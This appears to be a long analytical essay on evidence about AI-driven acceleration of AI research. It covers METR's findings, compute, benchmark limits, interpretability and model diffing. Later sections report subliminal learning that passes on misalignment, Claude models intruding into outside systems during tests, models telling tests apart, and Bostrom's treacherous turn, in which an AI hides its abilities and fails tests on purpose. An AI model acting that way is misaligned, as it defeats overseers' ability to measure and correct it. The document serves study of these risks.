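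The agreement between ten and twelve gives little support to either figure, because staff estimates are weak evidence and a small change to Cotra's assumptions changes the answer a lot. If the pace of software progress had risen by a factor of only 1.5, the initial gain in labour would be a factor of 2.25. Cotra's calculation also assumes that Anthropic did not speed up the growth of its experiment compute, an assumption that Karthik Tadepalli disputes.

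### The chips behind the experiments

Once AI lets researchers produce more ideas and write the code to test them faster, a company has a strong reason to give them more chips to run the tests. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this would bring AI's share of the acceleration below half. He borrows a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress = (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

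Suppose AI makes each researcher K times as productive and the company also multiplies its R&D compute by K. Software progress then speeds up by K^0.55 × K^0.45, which equals K. On a log scale, labour contributes 55% of the speed-up and compute 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportion attributes 44% to AI and 36% to the additional compute, with 20% left for other causes.

Cotra's calculation changes even more. If compute grows in step with AI's contribution, tripling software progress takes a threefold gain in labour instead of a ninefold one. That is below even the fourfold gain staff reported in March, so explaining the acceleration no longer seems to require a gain as large as the researchers' own estimates.

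METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but R&D compute also includes the chips that run experiments. One person METR interviewed described the staff as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Another said people could "spam 10 ideas" and see what worked, which requires ten sets of experiments. Both quotations appear in Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's argument.

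Tadepalli has no figures for Anthropic's R&D compute, so he infers its growth from what a sensible company would do. Anthropic's total compute spending is public, at least roughly. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts it at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. But these figures include the cost of serving customers. They also show rapid growth over the whole period, whereas Tadepalli's argument requires R&D compute to have started growing faster than before.

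According to Barlark's summary, he considers several ways AI's share might still be as high as 80%. Chips might become more expensive as a company uses more of them, because it has to buy them in a hurry or take them from paying customers. But the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling. Anthropic might have been slow to move its chips, but it would then have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, and Tadepalli would be "shocked" if a leading company gave its compute so little attention. Labour might also matter far more than the formula assumes, but the split between labour and compute would have to be about 90 to 10, and estimates of company spending suggest that compute should have the larger share.

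METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. Suppose AI triples researchers' productivity and the company triples its R&D compute, making software progress three times as fast. The extra compute alone would have made progress 3^0.45, or 1.64, times as fast, and AI alone would have made it 3^0.55, or 1.83, times as fast. Removing AI therefore eliminates 68% of the gain, while removing the extra compute eliminates 59%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because AI and compute make each other more useful. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the effect of compute that was worth adding only because of AI.

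How much of the acceleration came from extra chips matters because AI cannot make them. If the acceleration depended on Anthropic giving its researchers several times as many chips, it is weaker evidence of what a self-improvement loop could do with a fixed supply. It would also suggest that limits on R&D compute would slow progress more than METR's 80% figure implies. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that question. A full breakdown of R&D compute over time would be the most useful missing evidence on that question and on Tadepalli's.

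### OpenAI's pretraining record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of its models' pretraining loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI measured it on its own code, using models that had been through only the first stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

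According to scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to compute, the loss should have fallen more slowly. Suppose each doubling of compute removes a tenth of the avoidable part of the loss. Starting from 1, that part falls to 0.9, 0.81 and then about 0.73. The drops shrink from 0.1 to 0.09 to 0.08, so if a company doubles its compute at regular intervals, its loss will fall more and more slowly.

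Buying chips faster could hardly have made such a difference. Under a simple scaling law, a fall seven times as fast requires the logarithm of effective compute (the number of chips combined with the efficiency of the software) to grow at least seven times as fast. If a company's effective compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would now have to grow at least 4⁷-fold, or about 16,000-fold, a year. OpenAI must have changed something else, such as its training methods, its data or the design of its models.

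The record therefore supports the claim that AI progress sped up in 2026, without relying on AECI or Anthropic's data. But it doesn't show that AI caused the speedup. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests it expects the larger effect to come later. Loss on one company's code might also have fallen quickly because newer models learned from more code of the same kind. A sevenfold faster fall in loss doesn't mean that the models' usefulness grew seven times as fast, since nobody has a reliable way to convert loss into research ability.

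### A single speed-up or a compounding one

Anthropic may have doubled its pace once and then stayed at the new pace, or its progress may be compounding, with better models making the next gains come faster still. METR's data don't yet distinguish these possibilities, because they compare one period before October 2025 with one after it.

A one-time speed-up has happened before. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running forum thread, responded to METR's findings by pointing out that the best Epoch Capabilities Index scores had also begun rising about twice as fast in 2024. That acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI's introduction of reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. OpenAI's pace then stayed roughly constant. Nobody credited AI coding agents with the acceleration, because they weren't good enough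 yet.

Anthropic's models show no such break in 2024, but they show one of about the same size in late 2025. Each company sped up once, at a different time, so the industry as a whole didn't speed up twice, to four times its original pace. Nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit from reasoning training, but later.

Nostalgebraist's explanation may be the best alternative to METR's based on public data. METR acknowledges that its estimate could be too high if the earlier period was unusually slow. But Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the break, so nostalgebraist's explanation holds only if Anthropic didn't scale up this kind of training until later. It also doesn't explain OpenAI's record, which concerns a stage of training before reasoning training, though the two companies could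 have sped up for different reasons.

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) accepts METR's account and asks what it implies about the loop. He divides the loop into three stages. Better models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks the evidence for the first stage has become much stronger, because a moderate rise in the models' scores apparently brought a large increase in useful labour.

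He is more cautious about the second stage. He argues that because additional labour has already about doubled the pace, a shortage of compute can't limit progress as severely as some economists believe, though it could still slow progress later. But if Tadepalli is right that R&D compute grew along with labour, the doubling is weak evidence of what labour can do when compute is scarce.

For the third stage, Davidson notes that some of the recent speed-up came from progress being easier than expected, as with reinforcement learning. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should therefore conclude that research effort is more productive than they had thought, which would also strengthen the loop. Growth in R&D compute could explain part of the acceleration without AI's help or more productive research effort. Davidson considers an intelligence explosion moderately more likely than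 before, but far from inevitable. Six days later, he revised the piece to make his main conclusion conditional on taking METR's findings at face value, and added that the cause of the speed-up might be better coding, better performance at research or something else.

More time would help separate the two possibilities. On dprkay's reading of METR's graph, Anthropic's models have been gaining about 29 points a year. They will gain another 29 over the next year if that pace holds, or about 42 if it doubles over the course of that year.

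| Time from now | Gain at a constant pace | Gain if the pace doubles within a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7.3 points | 7.9 points | 0.7 |
| 6 months | 14.5 points | 17.3 points | 2.8 |
| 12 months | 29 points | 41.8 points | 12.8 |

The difference after three months is smaller than the 1.6- or 1.7-point gap between some pairs of models in METR's data that dprkay takes to be earlier and later versions of the same model. Even a fairly dramatic compounding process would therefore be hard to see on this index for about half a year, and saturated benchmarks could hide it for longer.

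A rising curve wouldn't be enough either, because extra chips and people can also produce one. Anthropic could test AI's contribution more directly by taking its newest models away from a few randomly chosen research teams for a month. It would give every team the same number of chips and compare how much progress they made. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether the benefit was growing fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of research problems. No company has published such a test.

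The rise in the share of work that Claude leads is the most direct evidence on compounding. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it by the end of that year. But Claude could lead more of the work even if each new model brought no larger a gain than the last. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis.

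## Why people may misjudge the pace

Even with eleven weeks of access to Anthropic, METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of either 1.3 or 3 times. Most people have much less information and judge AI's progress from their own use of it, published test scores and the models that companies choose to release. All of these can mislead them about how fast AI is improving, or how much AI has contributed to the improvement, even if nobody is hiding anything.

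### Developers who felt faster

The best evidence about personal impressions comes from a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large public software projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each of the 246 jobs, with equal probability. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

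| Source of the estimate | Change in working time when AI was allowed | Time for a job that takes an hour without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

The slowdown was calculated from the hours the developers themselves reported for each job, yet the same developers believed they had sped up. They were wrong about whether the AI had helped at all, and they barely changed their minds after doing the work.

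The trial doesn't show that AI slowed down programmers in general, even in 2025. The developers knew their projects very well, fewer than half had used Cursor before, and the projects had strict standards. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the setting that might explain the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. They also say that better prompting or a better scaffold might have produced a speedup instead.

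METR began a second trial later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR considered the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. If those were the tasks where AI helps most, the trial underestimated the benefit.

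In early 2026 METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, who said that AI made them about three times as fast. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, they gave lower median answers of between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour. It would have taken 24 hours by hand, but it's only as useful as two hours of her ordinary work. AI made her 24 times as fast at that task but only doubled the value of her hour. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think in terms of speed, which would make AI's contribution to research look too large.

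The survey also has weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. Seven respondents gave answers of ten times or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR could look at the public work of two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains.

Self-reports can also be too low. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR leans towards thinking that knowing about the 2025 trial made them more accurate, but that knowledge may instead have made them too sceptical. People who think only about speed may also overlook valuable projects they would never have attempted without AI. A company therefore can't correct its staff's estimates by dividing them all by a fixed number.

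### How METR estimates a time horizon

Tests should be more reliable than impressions, and METR's time horizon is among the most widely cited measures of AI progress. To estimate it, METR has skilled people do a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives a model the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

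where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half whatever β is. If β is 1 and the horizon is 12 hours, the model succeeds at 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

The human times are less certain than the curve suggests. People sometimes fail, and for some tasks nobody has succeeded, so METR has to estimate the time. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the forum user ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

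The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount doesn't change their growth rate. But ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one error that would change it. If more skilled people did METR's harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and recent models would have improved faster than the chart shows.

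### When models outgrow the tasks

Measuring a model's time horizon well requires plenty of tasks that the model fails. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. Suppose the hardest part of a collection is ten eight-hour tasks, and β is 1. Judging from those ten alone, a model that solves seven has a horizon of about 19 hours, one that solves eight has a horizon of 32 hours, and one that solves nine has a horizon of 72 hours. If a model solves all ten, the calculation gives no upper limit. A single lucky or unlucky attempt can therefore look like a major difference in ability.

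Something close to this happened with Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By June, METR (2026) had run Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. METR judged that Mythos 5 was roughly in line with the existing trend and probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The tests alone didn't establish this, and METR also relied on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

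METR can add longer tasks, but they cost more to build and check, as *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains. In the 2025 trial, METR paid developers $150 an hour. At that rate, one person's attempt at an eight-hour task costs $1,200, and one at an 80-hour task costs $12,000. METR would need several attempts at each of many such tasks, and the people who can do them have other work.

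The models may quickly outgrow those tasks too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year, so an 80-hour task would be as easy for next year's models as an eight-hour task is for this year's.

The November update added much longer tasks and some that require more judgement. Models did worse at judgement than at coding, especially where feedback is slow or success is hard to define. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That article summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. The models were also worse than people at scoring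 philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who worked on the shadow evaluations, welcomed the more open-ended tasks and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

That weakness limits both how fast AI can take over research and how well people can measure its progress. If models could design good evaluations, the tests might keep up with the models. For now, people have to write the evaluations, while the models they're testing improve tenfold a year on this scale.

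### Scores that flatten while ability rises

Benchmarks that report a percentage have a more obvious limit. Suppose a model starts with even odds of solving each task, and those odds double with every new version. Successive versions will score 50%, 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. The gains shrink from 17 points to 3, so someone who follows only the scores will think progress is slowing. Mistakes in a benchmark make this worse. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, and further progress doesn't show up.

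Switching to odds removes the flattening but doesn't prove that odds are the right scale. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no good scale of any kind. One degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody has shown that one more point on a capability index, or one more doubling of the time horizon, is always the same amount of extra ability. So the claim that Anthropic's pace has doubled means only that its models now gain points on a particular index twice as fast. Their usefulness to researchers may be growing faster or slower than that.

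### Abilities that depend on the scaffold

A model's score also depends on how people run it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved scaffold roughly tripled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench without any change to the weights. Anyone who tested the model only with the original scaffold would have underestimated what it could already do with better tools.

The date on a chart can be misleading. Suppose a company releases a model in January, and in June an outside engineer finds a scaffold that doubles its score. On a chart that plots the best score by release date, the January figure will be revised upward, while a chart that plots scores by test date will show a jump in June, even though nobody trained anything that month.

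This also makes it harder to say what AI has contributed. If an AI agent wrote the new scaffold, the jump in June is a case of AI improving AI. If the company merely allowed the model to write longer answers, most of the credit belongs to the extra compute. The published score would be the same. (Behaviour under test is a separate complication: METR's *Notes* report that recent models can increasingly tell alignment tests from capability tests.)

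### Tests that overstate the pace

Tests that models have outgrown and poor scaffolds make AI look weaker than it is, but automatic tests can also make it look stronger, because they leave out much of what makes work usable. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real jobs from public software projects like those in the developer trial. The agent's code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the jobs, but none of it was ready to use as it stood. It often lacked adequate tests or documentation, or fell short of the project's standards. Someone would have had to finish the work, which helps explain how models could do well on benchmarks in early 2025 while slowing experienced developers down.

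Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this gap has become enormous. OpenAI and Google have published data on how well AI handles the work their staff give it, and Naam compares these results with what benchmark scores would predict. He defines the horizon more strictly, as the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's.

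Naam's benchmark-based estimate for the best model available on 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work, which works out to about 12 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from the benchmark trend.

Weak models may not account for the whole gap. Critics have told Naam that some real tasks are impossible, for instance because a request leaves out information that nobody has. Suppose this is true of 15% of requests. To succeed 80% of the time overall, a model must then succeed at 94% of the rest. On the simple curve with β at 1, that cuts its 80% horizon to a quarter of its former length. This is a large distortion, but far short of a factor of 33. Another objection, that Anthropic's models may be well ahead, is hard to assess because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data.

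Naam's comparison is good evidence that a time horizon of many hours doesn't mean people can expect a model to finish many hours of ordinary work. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because a company can choose which research tasks to give its models and pay for many attempts at the ones that are easy to check.

### Models that outsiders can't test

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers only public models. METR sometimes measures them well after release and skips some. Suppose a company uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, and METR takes another two months to publish its horizon. If horizons double every 3.6 months, by then the company's newest model will have a horizon about twice as long as the published one.

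If a company holds back its models for longer and longer before releasing them, outsiders will underestimate the pace of progress. When the delay is always three months, outsiders see progress three months late but at its true pace. If the delay grows from three months to six over a year, they see only nine months of progress in that year and underestimate the pace by a quarter.

At Anthropic, the known gap between unreleased and public models is small. dprkay estimates that two unreleased models in METR's graph were about three weeks of progress ahead of public ones with the same dates. Even so, Mowshowitz reports that including unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that companies can use their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary customers. That number is a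 rough guess, but if it's anywhere near right, an outsider with access to the same model still wouldn't see what the company can do with it.

Companies also decide what to say about their research. In October 2026, TIME's *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a new report as "a rare look" at how companies that warn about self-improving AI are trying to build it. Even METR, which had unusual access, had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative. Staff at these companies may have a good idea of the pace months before the public, rival companies and governments do.

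### Forecasters who were surprised

People who follow AI progress for a living have misjudged it too. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Her 20th-to-80th percentile range was 15 to 40 hours. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 came within weeks, and by March she considered her forecast much too low. Import AI (2026) quotes her new guess of more than 100 hours by the end of the year, along with her doubt that the idea of a time horizon still works for tasks that long.

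The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expected faster AI progress than most forecasters did. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's findings imply an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7 times. They divide the doubled pace by the 1.2-fold pace that METR's figures imply without AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The group now expects AI to be able to replace all of a company's human researchers sometime in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

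The surprise could mean that progress was faster than the model allowed, or that METR's estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues mostly take the first view and look for what was wrong with their model. But METR's estimate is uncertain, and if extra chips explain much of the acceleration, as Tadepalli argues, AI's contribution was closer to what Lifland and colleagues had expected. Even after METR had measured the change, some of the people best placed to see it coming disagreed about its size.

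Forecasts have also been too high by some measures. Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario implied 80% horizons more than 100 times as long as those in OpenAI's and Google's internal data. The scenario can therefore appear to underestimate how much AI speeds up research while greatly overestimating how long AI can work reliably on its own.

### Whether every indicator could mislead at once

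One reply is that people don't rely on a single measure. Time horizons, capability indices, pretraining loss, staff surveys and the share of work that AI leads all come from different data and have different faults, so it's unlikely that so many of them would be wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures of capability and found clear acceleration in several of them around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024.

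This is a good reason to believe that AI has improved a great deal. People who kept running a wide range of tests would be very unlikely to miss a large rise in ability, because each test would have to fail separately. But this is a weaker reason to trust any particular estimate of the pace, since the tests share some faults. *Benchmarking real work* argues that all existing evaluations include too few "fuzzy" tasks, whose results are hard to judge. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up it found in mathematics and programming may not extend to work that is harder to check.

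Suppose AI is improving at twice its old pace on easily checked tasks and at its old pace on everything else. Four benchmarks made of easily checked tasks would all show the pace doubling, and so would their average. Adding a fifth benchmark of the same kind would make the result look more certain without making it a more accurate measure of overall progress.

The indicators also conflict. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss shows a sharp break in 2026, but two indices that combine many benchmarks, the Epoch Capabilities Index and MCI, which METR uses, do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more text before they answer. If so, a new model could be much better at predicting the next word without gaining as much on benchmarks that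 allow long answers. METR published the hypothesis on 5 December in a research note that had less review than its usual reports.

Most of the indicators would not show how much of the improvement came from AI, even if they all agreed. Controlled comparisons like the developer trial could help measure this, but they are getting harder to run because fewer people agree to work without AI.

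## Changes inside a model that its developers may not see

Developers have to examine a model itself to learn what has changed inside it, because even an exact measure of how fast it is improving would not show this. Some kinds of change are much easier to examine than others.

When an agent edits its scaffold, standard software lists every line it added or removed. A reviewer can see that the agent now runs its tests twice, or that it has deleted an instruction to ask for permission. A similar list of changes to a model's weights would be useless. Fine-tuning can slightly alter nearly every weight, and reading eight billion of them at one per second, without stopping, would take a person about 250 years. The reader would learn almost nothing, because a skill or a preference depends on how a great many weights act together on a particular input.

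### What interpretability tools can show

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a model do. Each neuron in a network combines many inputs into one output, and researchers once hoped to learn what each neuron detects. Then they found a neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cats and cars. Many concluded that networks use the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. They began training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe a model's activity as a mixture of "features" with clearer meanings.

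Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread this evidence. He works at Goodfire, a start-up that studies the insides of models. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, he says the neuron was responding to a V shape common to cats and cars. Almost none of the neurons in Inception v1's last layer were easy to understand, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. He now thinks researchers can understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights.

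*Media Monitor* also reports that others are unconvinced. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. The two sides may partly be measuring different kinds of understanding. Knowing what one neuron responds to doesn't explain how millions of neurons produce a decision, which is what a developer worried about a hidden change needs to know.

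Interpretability tools can also mislead. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

Two leading research teams have become less ambitious. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith and colleagues explained that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards catching bad behaviour and tracing its causes.

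Developers of a self-improving system may not need a full explanation of the new version, because their immediate question is how it differs from the old one. The technique for answering this is model diffing. However, unfamiliar activity could come from either the new training or the new text that researchers use to probe the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a way to separate the two. Researchers adapt a sparse autoencoder to the old model reading the new text, then to the new model reading the old text, and finally to the new model reading the new text. The features that appear only in the last setting are probably the ones that training introduced.

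Another method compares the probabilities that two versions of a model give to each possible next word. Suppose fine-tuning raises the chance that the next word is "cat" from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. Someone reading the model's answers would hardly notice, but a program comparing the probabilities would detect a tenfold rise. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses such differences, even on unrelated text, to identify the purpose of fine-tuning, and succeeded in some harder cases where an earlier method failed. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) is an attempt to turn differences in internal activity directly into English descriptions.

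These methods work on small models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reliably found the internal patterns causing new behaviour in ten models with between one and nine billion weights. Researchers had fine-tuned these models to believe false facts, for example, or to misbehave. Because each change was deliberate, the researchers could check the method's results. In a real self-improvement loop, thousands of changes may arrive together, most of them harmless, and nobody has a list of them to check against.

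### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found a case where reading the training data doesn't help developers avoid this problem. They called the effect subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats an earlier experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They filter out any answer that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers, and fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never sees the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, it names the cat more often than it did before fine-tuning, and sometimes adds "Purrfect!"

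Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment could pass from teacher to student in the same way, and that code and written reasoning, like numbers, could carry a trait. The effect did not appear when the teacher and student had different base models.

The reason for that limit is mathematical. Let θ₀ be the weights that both models start from, and suppose that training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For any text, let J be the table that records how much each of the model's outputs changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs on that text then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce that difference, its weights move by

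η JᵀJΔ

where η is the size of the step and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether this takes the student in the teacher's direction, multiply each weight's movement in the student by its movement in the teacher and add up the results:

Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

The right-hand side is a square, so it can't be negative. Whatever the text is about, the student either moves at least partly towards the teacher or doesn't move along that direction at all. If the student had started from different weights, it would have a different J, so the right-hand side would no longer be a square and the student could just as easily move away from the teacher.

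The proof covers one small step, and it guarantees the direction in which the student moves but not how far. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, whereas the cat-loving teacher had only received an instruction. So it doesn't establish that the effect will be large in practice, and Nief and colleagues found that it often isn't.

The researchers used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that reduces computation by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. With a teacher model that favored wolves, the share of answers mentioning wolves from a student built on the open model Qwen2.5-7B rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but only to 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. Another open model, Llama 3.1, didn't show it.

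The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. One set of students trained with a prompt that began "You are ChatGPT". When tested with the same prompt, they mentioned wolves in 97.9% of their answers, compared with 0.9% when tested with Qwen's usual prompt.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of particular settings and an unreliable way for a trait to spread. This is good evidence against the idea that every model silently inherits its teacher's character. The findings are less reassuring about testing, because anyone who tested those students only with the usual prompt would have concluded that training had reduced their preference for wolves. The original experiments also found the strongest and most consistent effects in OpenAI's models. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works,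 so nobody outside the company can check whether the same explanation holds there.

The finding matters for self-improvement because models increasingly write their successors' training data, as Claude Sonnet 5 did when it corrected faults in an early Claude Opus 4.8. A person could read every example in such a data set, find nothing wrong and approve data that passes on a trait. Some self-improvement loops are safer than others because the effect depends on the models sharing a starting point. A developer who trains each generation from new random weights should largely avoid the effect, but one who keeps fine-tuning copies of a single base model meets the condition every time.

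In its essay on AI that builds itself, Anthropic raises the possibility that today's rare misalignment could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood. For example, if a fault appeared in one conversation in 1,000 and became 1.5 times as common with each generation, it would appear in about three in 1,000 after three generations, which a routine test could easily miss. After ten generations, it would appear in about 58 in 1,000.

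Subliminal learning shows how a successor could acquire a disposition that its developers did not choose, such as liking wolves. But nobody has shown that a language model can pass a major skill to its successor through lists of numbers. The evidence from emergent misalignment also concerns how models behave more than what they can do, so a hidden jump in ability would need some other explanation.

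### When AI writes the code and reviews it

A code edit is readable, but somebody still has to read it. If an engineer spent an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code in 2024, then at the same reading speed they would have needed eight hours a day to keep up with Anthropic's eightfold rise in output per engineer by the second quarter of 2026, and 45 hours a day to keep up with the 45-fold rise by the third quarter. Anthropic acknowledges that human review has become a bottleneck.

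People could read a sample of the changes. An engineer who still has one hour a day could read about one in 45, and so would have a 2% chance of seeing any particular change. If 20 changes contained the same hidden fault, the engineer would have about a 36% chance of reading at least one of them, and might not recognise the fault even then.

Anthropic also has Claude check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it joins the company's code. When Anthropic tested this automated reviewer on old changes, it found about a third of the bugs that had later caused incidents on claude.ai. That result is better than it sounds, because people had already missed those bugs. But the test used code that Anthropic credits to its engineers, and Claude may be worse at finding mistakes in code it wrote itself.

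The writer and the reviewer may share blind spots. If a writer lets one fault in ten through and an independent reviewer misses one in ten of those, one fault in 100 survives. If the reviewer misses exactly the faults that the writer does, one in ten survives, and the review makes people more confident without removing any faults. Anthropic also uses Claude to judge whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded. By that measure, success on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. The rise may well be real, but a session with a fault that Claude can't recognise would count as a success.

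The company's staff can lose track of what they have been doing even when nobody is careless. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

Records of what models do have grown even faster than code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases where Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. One case happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, which would take a person about 77 years of full-time work at one minute per transcript. The search found no other case as serious.

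### Bostrom's argument about concealment

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered an AI system that deliberately hides its abilities and goals, unlike the systems discussed so far. Suppose its developers would not accept its goals. While it is weak, they can restrict, retrain or delete it, so behaving well serves its goals better than behaving badly. If it is clever enough to work this out, it may also under-report its progress and deliberately fail some of the harder tests to avoid alarming anyone. It keeps this up until it is strong enough that people can't stop it, and then it no longer has a reason to hide. Bostrom called this change a "treacherous turn". If he is right, years of good behaviour from a weak system are poor evidence of how a strong one will behave.

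The argument assumes a lot about the system. Its goals have to last beyond its current task and conflict with its developers' goals. It has to know roughly how they test it and what they would do about a worrying result. It also has to hide its ability in every running copy, because one copy that revealed the ability could expose the others.

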